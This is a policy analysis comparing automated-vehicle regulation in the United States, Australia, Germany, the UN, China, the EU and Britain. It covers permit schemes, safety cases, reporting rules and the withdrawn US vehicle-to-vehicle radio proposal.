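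Developers mainly want predictability and one set of national rules, but they accept some binding rules. At a July 2026 hearing on a bill that would let driverless services operate in Washington, DC, their representatives supported a permit system but worried about its caps on vehicles and its tax on miles driven, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

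City transport departments want more specific federal guidance, based on what has happened on their streets. Their association, NACTO, asks NHTSA in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) to address crews' inability to move vehicles quickly from emergency scenes and to set out what it expects of remote assistance. AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework* reports that state highway officials accept that vehicle safety is a federal matter but want states and localities to keep the main authority over the rules of the road.

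Safety campaigners are more concerned with who writes the tests. In July NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to develop performance standards. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that the consortium must not replace binding requirements made through the normal federal process. If NHTSA puts the consortium's tests through public notice and comment, outsiders will at least be able to object to any that suit the designs of the firms involved.

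### Bills in Congress

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would override state and local rules that prohibit automated passenger vehicles. It would also require a safety case from the manufacturer in place of a federal standard. That would make documentation mandatory, as the NTSB wanted after the Tempe crash, but its value would depend on whether NHTSA had the staff and the power to reject poor safety cases.

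A House committee left the bill out of the large transport package it approved in the spring, although the package contains similar language on safety cases for automated lorries. In the summer, the Eno Center for Transportation thought neither the bill nor a similar one was likely to pass in the current session. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

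The same deadline applies to a narrower proposal, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which Kevin Mullin, a Democrat from the San Francisco Bay Area, introduced in late July. It would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for how automated vehicles deal with emergency crews. San Francisco's leaders support the bill, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

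## Trial permits in Victoria, California and Germany

A government that does not yet know what to require of automated vehicles can allow a few on the road under permits. In 2020, Lee and Hess compared the trial rules of Australia, the United States and Germany. They chose Victoria as the Australian example and California as the American one, because US federal guidance was voluntary and California had binding rules. Victoria still uses trial guidelines from 2018, but California replaced much of its system in April 2026.

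### Victoria

Australia's National Transport Commission, which develops transport rules for the states, issued national trial guidelines in May 2017. *Designing National Guidelines for Automated Vehicle Trials in Australia* (Bolsin, 2018) describes the brief as writing "future proof" guidelines for a kind of transport that people had rarely seen. The commission's *AV trial guidelines* prefer a performance-based framework to putting trial requirements into legislation.

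The guidelines were worded very generally. They asked organisers to carefully consider vulnerable road users and to consider how a trial might affect existing infrastructure, but an organiser could do both without changing anything.

The second edition of the National Transport Commission's *Guidelines for trials of automated vehicles in Australia* (2020) is firmer about procedure, requiring organisers to address every criterion or explain why it does not apply. The operator of a driverless shuttle, for example, can state that the shuttle has no driver to hand over to. By then companies had run trials in every state and territory, so the loose wording evidently did not deter them, though this is not evidence of how safe the trials were.

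Victoria turned the national advice into law. The state approved trials case by case until a permit scheme took effect on 27 February 2018, according to *Steering the future* by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth. An applicant must submit a safety management plan under the 13 headings listed in *Automated Driving System (ADS) permit scheme* (2018). Two of them, "road infrastructure" and "risks to other road users", cover the same topics as the advice, but under the scheme an official reads the answers and can refuse the permit.

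Each permit also requires the holder to follow its own plan. If a company's plan said its shuttle would stay below 20 km/h near a school, for example, going faster would breach the permit. The authority adds conditions about the roads, areas and circumstances of each trial. Victoria thus gets precise rules without writing them for everyone in advance. This is practical for a handful of trials, but an official has to judge each one, and two companies may get different conditions.

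Lee and Hess report that Victoria required companies to record every trial in real time to monitor the vehicle's performance, location and compliance. Violations carried fines of A$79,285 for a company and A$15,857 for an individual. According to Victoria's transport department, the permit holder counts as the driver while the vehicle is in automated mode and must report a serious incident within 24 hours. If someone steals the vehicle or tampers with the ADS, the permit is suspended as soon as the authority hears of it.

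The abstract *Victoria's automated driving system (ADS) permit scheme* (2019) calls the scheme performance-based. Most of the scheme's requirements concern process, because the company must write a plan and follow it but does not have to reach any stated level of safety. The abstract also says trials may take place with or without a human driver, whereas Lee and Hess list a safety driver as compulsory in Victoria.

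Queensland TMR, the transport department of another Australian state, wanted clearer and more detailed national guidance on how to choose a trial vehicle and what technical information to supply. It said the biggest obstacle to trials on its public roads had been that vehicles, particularly shuttles, did not meet standards unrelated to the ADS. Flexible trial guidelines could not solve that problem, which resembles the one Zoox faced in the United States.

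### California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits:

- **Testing with a driver:** a trained safety driver sits at the wheel.
- **Driverless testing:** nobody sits at the wheel, but a person elsewhere monitors the vehicle.
- **Deployment:** the public may use the vehicles, and the company may charge fares if it also has the other licences it needs.

A company that wants to test in California must show that it can pay US$5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. For driverless testing, it must also have a communication link that reports the vehicle's location and status and lets remote staff talk to any passengers. California has required this link since 2018, so a rule can cover communication early without fixing the vehicle's design. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the 2026 rules, also requires a backup network and makes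 the company state the average and longest delays on the link, but it sets no maximum delay.

California's 2018 rules set no minimum distance for moving from one permit to the next. A company must now normally complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before deployment, or 500,000 at each stage for heavy vehicles. These distances are easy to check, but they measure experience rather than safety, and 50,000 miles is far too short to estimate a car's risk of killing someone.

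Companies must also describe their safety case. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that no overarching safety standard exists for an ADS, so each company may choose its methods but must say which ones it used. The DMV follows the usual argument for flexible rules here, but it sets exact numbers for mileage and reporting.

The DMV can now also impose milder penalties. Under the 2018 rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When robotaxis from Cruise, a General Motors company, blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50 per cent cut in the fleet. In October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet (6 metres) after another driver had knocked her into its path, and Cruise lost its permit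 amid claims that it had misrepresented the crash. The DMV can now restrict a fleet's size, area or hours without negotiating. Police have been able to issue notices for traffic violations since July 2026, but the notices carry no set penalty.

### How disengagement reports failed

Until 2026, companies testing in California had to report each year how often their vehicles "disengaged", meaning that the automated mode was switched off. Under the old definition, which the Assembly's paper quotes, a disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take over at once. The second condition depends on a guess, because a driver who takes over near a cyclist does not know whether the car would have passed safely.

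The DMV says the same rule covers any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. If the department and the legislature's staff understood the rule differently, companies probably did too. Lee and Hess found that manufacturers reported inconsistently even though they all used the same form.

They also point out that safety drivers may have a motive not to intervene, because fewer disengagements look better. Suppose two companies test identical cars for 100,000 miles each, and each meets 100 doubtful situations. One company's drivers take over every time, while the other's take over only 20 times. The first company reports a disengagement every 1,000 miles and the second every 5,000, so the company whose drivers took more chances appears five times as good.

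People nevertheless used the figures to compare companies. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, criticised the robotaxi developer Nuro for recording 244 disengagements over 157,561 miles in 2025, after 103 over 210,544 miles in 2024. That is one every 646 miles, down from one every 2,044. The totals don't show whether the software got worse or whether Nuro moved to harder streets, told its drivers to be more careful or counted more broadly.

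The descriptions of individual events were more useful than the totals. BMW reported trouble with poor lane markings, Honda with predicting the behaviour of others, and Waymo with detecting an object clearly. But the reports covered only vehicles on testing permits, so they left out the commercial service, where Waymo was driving far more miles and a failure would affect paying passengers.

Lee and Hess recommended standardising the reports. The DMV abolished them instead, on the ground that they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Commenters had asked for this partly to spare companies from reporting routine takeovers. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies file now:

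| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |
| System failures that made a person take over | Monthly | No | Quarterly |
| Vehicles stuck in a traffic lane | No | Monthly | Quarterly |

The hard braking report most directly corrects the old fault. A company must report any braking by the ADS that reduces speed by at least 3 m/s, at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or more. Companies can determine from the car's data whether this happened, so two companies should count the same event the same way. The measure is also relevant because 58 per cent of the automated vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

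Even when the measure is exact, a company that wants a low count has a reason to brake late or gently. The crash in Tempe showed how dangerous late braking can be. The DMV partly guards against this by also collecting collision reports and asking what object the ADS had perceived and how far away it was.

The system failure report is closer to the old one. It covers a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the ADS from driving reliably. The rule includes degraded performance, and companies may no longer omit an event because a simulation predicts it would have ended harmlessly. But the company must still decide whether the driver was reacting to a malfunction or just being cautious, and there is still no report if the driver never takes over. In Tempe, the software misjudged a pedestrian although no part had broken down. If the operator had braked in time, Uber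 could have argued that there was no malfunction to report.

Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether companies now count alike.

### Germany

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow conditional automation, roughly SAE Level 3. The ADS must comply with traffic law and detect when the driver needs to take control. The driver need not pay full attention constantly, but must be able to switch the system off at any moment and must take over without delay when prompted. "Without delay" is vague, but UN Regulation No. 157 later added time limits for one kind of system.

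The Act also requires a data recorder, or "black box", which helps establish whether the driver or the system was at fault. If a driver ignores a request to take over and the car crashes, both the driver and the owner can be liable, and in a trial the owner is usually the testing company. The driver is not liable for a crash caused by an ADS malfunction. In Victoria and California, by contrast, liability falls on the company responsible for the trial. Critics of the German law complained that it did not make clear who owned the recorder's data, which matters when a driver and a manufacturer blame each other.

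In 2017 Germany still regulated higher levels of automation through individual permits. A further law in 2021 allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas, overseen by a technical supervisor who can be outside the vehicle. The liability rules that Lee and Hess describe were written for vehicles with a person at the wheel, so they cover only part of German law today.

### The ten recommended practices

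Lee and Hess drew ten "best practices" from the three places. Grouped by what they regulate, they are:

| Subject | Recommended practice |
|---|---|
| People | A safety driver in the vehicle for now; a separate licence for testing with a remote monitor; training for both |
| Control | An easy way for either person to switch the system off at any time |
| Planning | A full safety management plan |
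| Records and reports | Real-time recording of trials; a black box; standardised disengagement reports |
| Money and penalties | Substantial fines; substantial insurance |

Four of the ten practices are duties to plan, record or report, and most of the others concern staff or money. A few require equipment in the vehicle, such as a recorder, but none specifies the sensors, software or layout. A company could comply with all ten using cameras alone or a full set of lasers and radar. None of the practices sets a level of performance, so a company whose car drives badly could also comply.

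The most restrictive requirement is the safety driver, which California had already made optional in 2018. This requirement limits how companies may run a trial rather than what they may build, so a government can drop it later without requiring companies to redesign their vehicles.

The list contains nothing about V2X, although the paper's title refers to "connected and automated vehicles". Remote monitors must be able to switch the system off, which implies a working link, but Lee and Hess do not say how reliable it should be. This fits the objection that general rules tend to leave out communication, though California's rules did require a link.

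### What the comparison can show

Lee and Hess began with seven countries and dropped China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea because their rules were much less developed. Within Australia, they chose Victoria over two other states because it dealt with safety in more detail. Choosing places with detailed rules is a sensible way to collect ideas for regulation, but it cannot show whether the rules prevent crashes, since every place in the sample has many rules. Arizona, which has weaker oversight, would have been a useful contrast.

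The practices are "best" in that they respond to concerns the three governments share. Lee and Hess did not test them against crash records, and they acknowledge that one set of practices may not suit every country or type of vehicle. The three laws also differ in purpose, since California and Victoria license trials by companies, while the German Act governs cars that ordinary people can buy and use.

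Since 2021 companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, according to the Assembly's paper. California's new mileage reports will make it possible to calculate its crash rate, but a fair comparison would need the same figures from states with fewer rules.

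## UN Regulation No. 185 and the detail China and the European Union add

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that wrote the lane-keeping regulation adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. The two share most of their technical content and cover automated driving systems from Level 3 upwards. Both describe good driving in very general terms and rely on an authority to judge the manufacturer's evidence. Victoria's officials already read a company's safety plan before they allow a small trial, and the UN regulations extend this approach to the sale of driverless vehicles in unlimited numbers. China and the European Union have added more detail, but some of it still leaves the hardest judgements to officials.

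### Two texts under two treaties

The forum wrote two texts because its members belong to different treaties. Regulation No. 185 comes under the 1958 Agreement, whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. GTR No. 26 comes under the 1998 Agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. A GTR is a non-binding template, and each country decides whether and how to put it into its own law, according to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the law firm Covington's Inside Global Tech.

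Each member should still start its national process for adopting all or part of a GTR, and explain in writing if it concludes that it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) expect Canada to update its vehicle standards in the coming years.

Regulation No. 185 was voted on in June but is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 Agreement on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. If adopted, it would take effect immediately, at the end of January 2027.

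Driverless vehicles also have to meet older UN regulations, some of which assume a human driver. In March 2026 France reported on 93 proposals to amend these regulations, which the forum aimed to adopt in June alongside the new texts. NHTSA has been working on equivalent changes to its own standards, a few at a time, since 2018.

### The duties on manufacturers

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, quotes the main driving requirements from the January draft of the GTR. The system must comply with traffic rules and perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Its driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". These requirements are the same for a lorry on a motorway and a shuttle on a campus.

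Most of the remaining text covers how the manufacturer must support a claim that its vehicle drives this well. The manufacturer must first have a safety management system, which extends to its control of suppliers and is audited by an authority. The draft GTR did not specify how often audits must happen, what qualifications the auditors need, or whether one country must accept another's audit. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed common audit provisions and mutual recognition of the certificates.

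The manufacturer must then write a safety case. The case must include the claims, arguments and evidence, and describe the system, its operational design domain and the safety concept. An independent reviewer must examine the case, but the draft GTR left open whether the reviewer could work for the manufacturer.

The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The simulation requirements are exact. A manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible, and the Alliance complains that the paperwork extends to the qualifications of individual staff. But the draft did not specify how many scenarios or kilometres would be enough. The manufacturer must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations and justify its selection.

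Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them, report "significant" and "critical" occurrences, and file periodic reports. The draft counted an injury as reportable if it needed medical attention, which the Alliance says could include someone buying a bandage at a pharmacy. It also counted crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed, although a very minor bump can break a sensor and immobilise an automated car. California's disengagement reports failed partly because companies counted disengagements differently, and the UN reports could have the same problem. The European Commission has since proposed measurable criteria, including thresholds for how abruptly a crash changes a vehicle's speed.

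Each vehicle must also have a data recorder. A May 2026 proposal for the final text, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made image recording mandatory from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. A recording of this length would have covered the Tempe crash from first detection to impact.

Japan's delegate, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The regulation therefore consists mostly of process requirements under a vague functional rule.

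### A safety case for one hazard

Suppose a company wants approval for a robotaxi that drives on city streets with a 50 km/h speed limit. One hazard is a child who walks out from between two parked vans, hidden from the sensors until the last moment. The company and figures are invented, but the example's structure follows the regulation.

| Part of the case | What the company submits | What the assessor has to judge |
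|---|---|---|
| Claim | The vehicle avoids every child that a competent and careful driver would avoid | What such a driver would do on this street |
| Argument | It slows to 40 km/h beside parked vans and starts braking within half a second of seeing a child | Whether 40 km/h is slow enough |
| Simulation | 100,000 runs with different gaps, lighting and walking speeds | Whether the simulated sensors fail when real ones would |
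| Track tests | 60 runs with a child dummy and no contact | How much 60 runs can prove |
| Road driving | 2 million kilometres with 40 similar events and no injuries | Whether those streets resemble the ones the vehicle will use |

A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a half-second delay needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 14 metres from 40 km/h. If a child steps out 12 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops about 3 metres short, while one travelling at 40 km/h is still moving at about 21 km/h when it hits the child.

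The assessor must therefore decide whether a careful driver would have slowed to 30 km/h beside the vans. If so, the crash was preventable and the claim is false, even if every test result is accurate. If a careful driver would also have driven at 40 km/h, the company can argue that it has met the requirement. The lane-keeping regulation provides a formula for deciding the equivalent question about cut-ins, but Regulation No. 185 leaves the decision to the people reading the case.

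The track tests are also weaker evidence than they look. A vehicle that hits the dummy in one run out of twenty would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing all 60 runs without contact. To rule out rarer failures, the company has to rely on its simulation, so the assessor needs to know a good deal about how sensors behave in simulations. This is probably why the drafters were so exact about this subject.

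According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a company can fill in a matrix of test cases and mark each one as a pass or a fail where a regulation contains a metric, but needs a convincing argument, backed by numbers, where it contains only a general requirement. The paper adds that working out which collisions a competent driver could prevent is still an important research topic. Assessors will therefore have to apply the benchmark while researchers are still trying to measure it.

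Through mutual recognition, each of these judgements also affects other countries. If one authority accepts 40 km/h, the vehicle can generally be sold there too. A manufacturer that can choose where to apply may prefer the authority with the most lenient assessors.

### American objections

The Alliance supported the GTR but wanted changes before the United States applied it. It argued that nobody can measure performance against a "competent and careful" driver without an agreed baseline. It also called the ban on causing collisions unachievable, because sensors can be obscured and no vehicle can stop instantly. The second objection is only partly convincing, since the rule concerns collisions that the system causes and a robotaxi hit from behind at a red light would not violate it.

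The Alliance would rather rely on the "absence of unreasonable risk", another principle in the GTR, which it considers more workable and easier to defend in law. That may be true for manufacturers, but the principle is no easier to measure. An assessor would still have to decide whether passing parked vans at 40 km/h is an unreasonable risk.

The Alliance also complains that the process requirements are too detailed. It says the prescribed structure for safety cases would force companies to rearrange work they have already done in another form, and that long documents can slow down software improvements. Manufacturers have an interest in less paperwork, but the Alliance is right that the UN text does not match American law. That law requires objective standards for the vehicle's performance, while the UN text is vague about performance and detailed about the company's procedures. The Alliance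 suggests that NHTSA put any safety case duty in a separate regulation on documents and reporting, and check compliance through audits rather than approval before sale.

It also says that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the GTR envisages. If so, this is a serious problem for Regulation No. 185 in particular, because the countries applying it have to approve vehicles before sale. New Zealand's building inspectors faced a similar problem with the leaky houses.

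American officials who register vehicles and license drivers were more favourable. Their association, AAMVA (2026), supported rules that state what the system must achieve without specifying sensors or algorithms. It asked for independent third-party review of every safety case, as well as public summaries and periodic updates based on experience. A useful summary would have to include the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

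### China's mandatory standard

China helped draft the GTR while writing its own standard. At a UN meeting in January 2026, its delegate said the national rule would build on the GTR draft "with additional and more detailed provisions". China published the standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July, after a public consultation that ran from 17 to 24 June, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it excludes automated parking. It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024, so manufacturers had about two years to work with a detailed document before the government made one compulsory. GlobalAutoRegs gives the start dates as 1 July 2027 for new vehicle types and 1 July 2028 for all types.

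The general benchmark is nearly the same as the UN's. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a summary for European companies, says that the system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver and must not pose unreasonable risk to others. The additions are mostly about how manufacturers and authorities establish this:

- The standard sets more specific requirements for each level of automation and for particular driving scenarios.
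- Companion standards contain test scenarios suited to Chinese traffic, for use in simulation, on test tracks and on roads.
- A third party has to run confirmatory tests, whereas the draft GTR let each country decide whether to have any.
- Manufacturers must explain the system's limits on the dashboard, on websites and through other channels as well as in the owner's manual.

*China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that there is also a 17-page appendix on how to compile the safety documents. Regulators can review a company's safety management system periodically. TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects covered.

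If the driver of a Level 3 car does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes as part of its minimum risk manoeuvre. This driving requirement could affect vehicle design considerably. A traffic-jam system that can only stop in its own lane, as the first version of the UN lane-keeping regulation allowed, would apparently not qualify. Manufacturers can choose which sensors to use, but they must fit enough to detect vehicles approaching from behind.

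Gu Jianmin, chief technology officer of the parts supplier Valeo's Chinese business, told Xiao and Ge that the standard removes barriers to mass production and will force carmakers to improve. Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association thinks it will help stop carmakers from using customers as test subjects. No manufacturer has yet had to comply, so both views are predictions.

Standard scenarios make results easier to compare, and two laboratories testing the same car should reach similar conclusions. China keeps the management review and the safety dossier alongside the tests, which should make it harder for a company to pass just by tuning its software to the scenarios. The cost falls mainly on foreign manufacturers, who may need more evidence for China than for Regulation No. 185 alone. SESEC advises European companies to identify the differences and estimate the cost of adapting.

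### The European regulation and automated parking

The European Union has had rules for driverless vehicles since August 2022, when the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The rules allow approval for specific uses, but only in small series of at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. Manufacturers could therefore start selling under fairly general rules, while the cap limited the harm from a bad approval. The American exemption for vehicles such as Zoox's has a similar cap.

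In March 2026 the Commission lifted the cap for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself after its driver gets out and later returns to a pick-up point. It also added more detailed requirements. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits these cars to 30 km/h while parking and lists the manoeuvres to test, such as leaving a parking space as another car approaches. Other driverless vehicles remain subject to the cap.

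Some of the tests are very specific. The tester places an object in the car's path in up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve, in the centre of a parking space, and within a metre of the point where a ramp reaches a constant slope. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to.

The Commission has standardised where the object goes, but the manufacturer specifies the smallest object and the approval authority sets the criteria for passing. If one manufacturer specifies a small child and another a standing adult, the same eight tests could differ greatly in difficulty. An authority can object to the adult, but it has to notice the problem and defend its objection.

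The car must also avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. For parking, this rule replaces the equivalent general requirements, which are less strict, and it is realistic only because the car is slow. Even so, a car that brakes as in the earlier example needs almost 2 metres to stop from 10 km/h, so it could still hit someone who stepped out directly in front of it.

The parking rules also set functional requirements for communication. The car may use its own sensors, sensors installed in the garage, or both. If it relies on outside information, the manufacturer must ensure that the information is available, compatible and secure. A government can evidently regulate communication links in general terms without requiring every car to have one.

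The main differences between the three sets of rules are as follows.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | China's GB 44721-2026 | EU Regulation 2022/1426, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Level 3 and above, in most kinds of road vehicle | Levels 3 and 4, except parking | Fully automated vehicles for specific uses |
| Benchmark | A competent and careful human driver | A competent, attentive human driver | No unreasonable risk; no collisions in the car's path when parking |
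| Test scenarios | Manufacturer selects and defends them | Companion standards contain them | The regulation lists them for parking |
| Limit on numbers | None | None reported | 1,500 a year per type, except for parking |
| Status in early December 2026 | Due to take effect in late January 2027 | Compulsory for new types from July 2027 | In force; parking rules since 24 March 2026 |

Inside Global Tech expects the European Union to bring Regulation No. 185 into its approval system soon after the UN process ends. The March amendment already adjusted several EU definitions to match the UN's. Adopting the regulation would give manufacturers a route to large-scale approval for uses other than parking, under a much less specific text.

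### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Act contains no tests and leaves the details to later regulations. It also allows for automated vehicles sometimes breaking traffic rules, because it defines a vehicle as travelling "legally" if the risk of it committing an infraction is acceptably low. This is more realistic than a flat duty to comply with traffic law, but someone still has to decide what "acceptably low" means. Crossing a solid white line to pass a fallen branch might be acceptable, while crossing one every day to save time presumably would not.

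### Two words with several meanings

All these laws depend on the words "safety" and "risk". In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), Nolte and colleagues examined how UN, EU, German and British rules for Level 3 systems and above use these words, and found that the rules differ considerably in consistency. UN and EU rules treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and mostly consider physical harm to people. The German ordinance on driverless vehicles uses both words ambiguously. Britain's Act does not explicitly define either, though Nolte and colleagues think it could be an interesting example for others.

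Regulation No. 185 requires both careful driving and the absence of unreasonable risk, so two competent authorities could apply the same text to the same fleet and disagree. For example, a robotaxi fleet might injure four people over a distance in which careful human drivers would injure ten, but three of the four injuries might happen beside stopped buses, a situation that careful drivers almost always handle safely. An authority that judges the total risk would probably approve the fleet, but one that compares it with a careful driver in each situation would reject it, or at least keep it away from bus stops.

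The narrow focus on physical harm also leaves out obstruction, such as a robotaxi blocking a junction. The UN text covers this in a separate requirement not to disrupt traffic unreasonably, so an assessor must also decide what counts as unreasonable.

### What interpretation guidance can settle

Defenders of the general wording reply that guidance will give these terms a common meaning. The UN forum has prepared a Guidance and Interpretation Document for both texts. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a table that sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples, on topics ranging from driving in critical situations to the credibility of simulations. According to a later draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the guidance introduces no new obligations.

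Experts argued over several of the explanations in April and May 2026:

- **Causing a collision.** SAE International proposed that a manufacturer analyse the root cause of any collision during real-world or confirmatory testing. If the system contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the cause, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).
- **Collisions as failures.** Another proposal removed "collision" from the examples of a failure to meet the driving requirements, because some crashes are unavoidable or are someone else's fault. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* gives this reasoning.
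- **Disrupting traffic.** Britain wanted to make clear that a car may join a motorway or slow for traffic lights even though others have to adjust their speed, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records.
- **Stopping after a failure.** One proposed text accepts a stop in the lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking place, depending on the situation and what the system can do.

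These explanations would prevent some foolish readings, such as treating every red light as a disruption, and make authorities more consistent about which collisions to investigate. But they mostly clarify what a requirement covers, with much less detail on how good a system has to be. The assessor in the invented case could not use any of the four to decide whether to accept 30 or 40 km/h beside parked vans. A document that cannot add obligations is unlikely to set a binding threshold, though a well-chosen example might become one in practice if authorities keep following it.

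According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, about two months after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect. Some countries wanted to finish it sooner, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations. Authorities can use the drafts in the meantime. The European Commission (2025) issued an interpretation document for its own regulation about three years after adopting the regulation, which suggests that such guidance takes time.

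Case-by-case experience may eventually clarify the vague terms more than the document does. In October 2026 a new UN workshop met for the first time, and authorities and manufacturers began to organise the exchange of questions and practices under the two texts. If the workshop collects decisions and the reasons for them, it could make the terms more precise without an amendment, though trade secrets will make that difficult.

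Although the regulation is worded generally, it still contains mistakes that need correcting, and guidance cannot do that. In October Britain circulated a list of them, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Some requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. The text does not define "area of operation", and its definition of a "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group asked for clearer rules on handing control back to a person, including when the handover begins.

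### Systems driven by a single AI model

Many automated driving systems divide the work into stages. One part of the software detects a pedestrian, another predicts where the pedestrian will go, and a third plans the car's path. An end-to-end system uses a single AI model for the whole task. In a paper for the UN drafting group in October 2026, Japan said that such systems can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. It also listed concerns that people can see little of the model's reasoning and may struggle to reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of a crash.

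The paper is an early test of the claim that general rules adapt to new technology. In one respect, Regulation No. 185 clearly supports that claim. It does not require separate stages for perception and planning, so a manufacturer can apply for approval of an end-to-end system without waiting for an amendment. If the drafters had required a separate pedestrian detector, for example, they would already have had to rewrite the text.

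The safety case is harder to adapt. In the example of the child, a company with separate stages can show that its detector found the dummy within a fifth of a second and that its planner then triggered full braking. A company with a single model may be able to show only that the car stopped. If that car fails once in a thousand simulated runs, engineers may not be able to say why, or whether retraining has removed the fault or moved it to another situation. The proposed guidance on collisions relies on root cause analysis, which Japan expects to be difficult.

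This problem affects performance tests less. Testers can measure whether a car stops for a dummy on a track without knowing anything about its software, and the lane-keeping regulation's cut-in threshold would apply equally to both designs. Poor reproducibility would still weaken the results, and a finite set of tests would still miss rare failures. But opaque software makes a manufacturer's explanations less reliable as evidence, which strengthens the case for measuring behaviour. A regulation that relies mainly on those explanations may therefore need more tests as AI models do more of the driving.

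Japan, which has not yet proposed new requirements, suggested that the group identify the issues and discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own rules before drafting amendments. The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system" that would regulate how a company handles its data, training, testing and model changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal aims to avoid product-specific AI test procedures and new approvals for model updates. Such a system would suit software that changes every few weeks, but it would add another process requirement to a regulation that already has many, and it would not by itself show that a new model drives better than the old one.

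The timetable for amendments is no faster than it was for the lane-keeping regulation. Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that in November 2026 seven members, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, asked the forum to authorise a second phase of work. The group expects at least two rounds of changes, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Makers of faster lane-keeping systems had to wait until 2023 for approval, but manufacturers of end-to-end systems can get it before the amendments if an authority accepts their evidence.

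## The proposed United States mandate for vehicle-to-vehicle radio

UN Regulation No. 185 and the American brake standard both assess one vehicle at a time. That approach does not suit vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V), the part of V2X that links vehicles directly, because a car's radio can warn other cars only if they can receive and decode its signals. In January 2017 NHTSA proposed Standard No. 150, which would have required a V2V radio in every new light vehicle. It withdrew the proposal in November 2023, before any manufacturer had to comply.

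### The basic safety message

Each car would have broadcast a short "basic safety message", as NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017) explains. The draft text of the standard specified the contents and how accurate they had to be:

| Content | Permitted error |
|---|---|
| Time | 1 millisecond |
| Position | 1.5 metres horizontally and 3 metres in height (one standard deviation) |
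| Speed | 1 km/h |
| Heading | 2 degrees above 45 km/h, 3 degrees at lower speeds |
| Acceleration, forwards and sideways | 0.3 m/s² |
| Steering wheel angle | 5 degrees |
| Length and width of the car | 0.2 metres |

The message also gave the car's path over roughly the last 300 metres and a prediction of the curve it was about to follow. If the car braked at more than 0.4 g (about 4 m/s²), deployed an air bag or had a flat tyre, it had to add a warning flag within a quarter of a second. To protect privacy, the message could not contain a number plate or anything else that identified the owner. Instead, it carried a random number that changed every five minutes.

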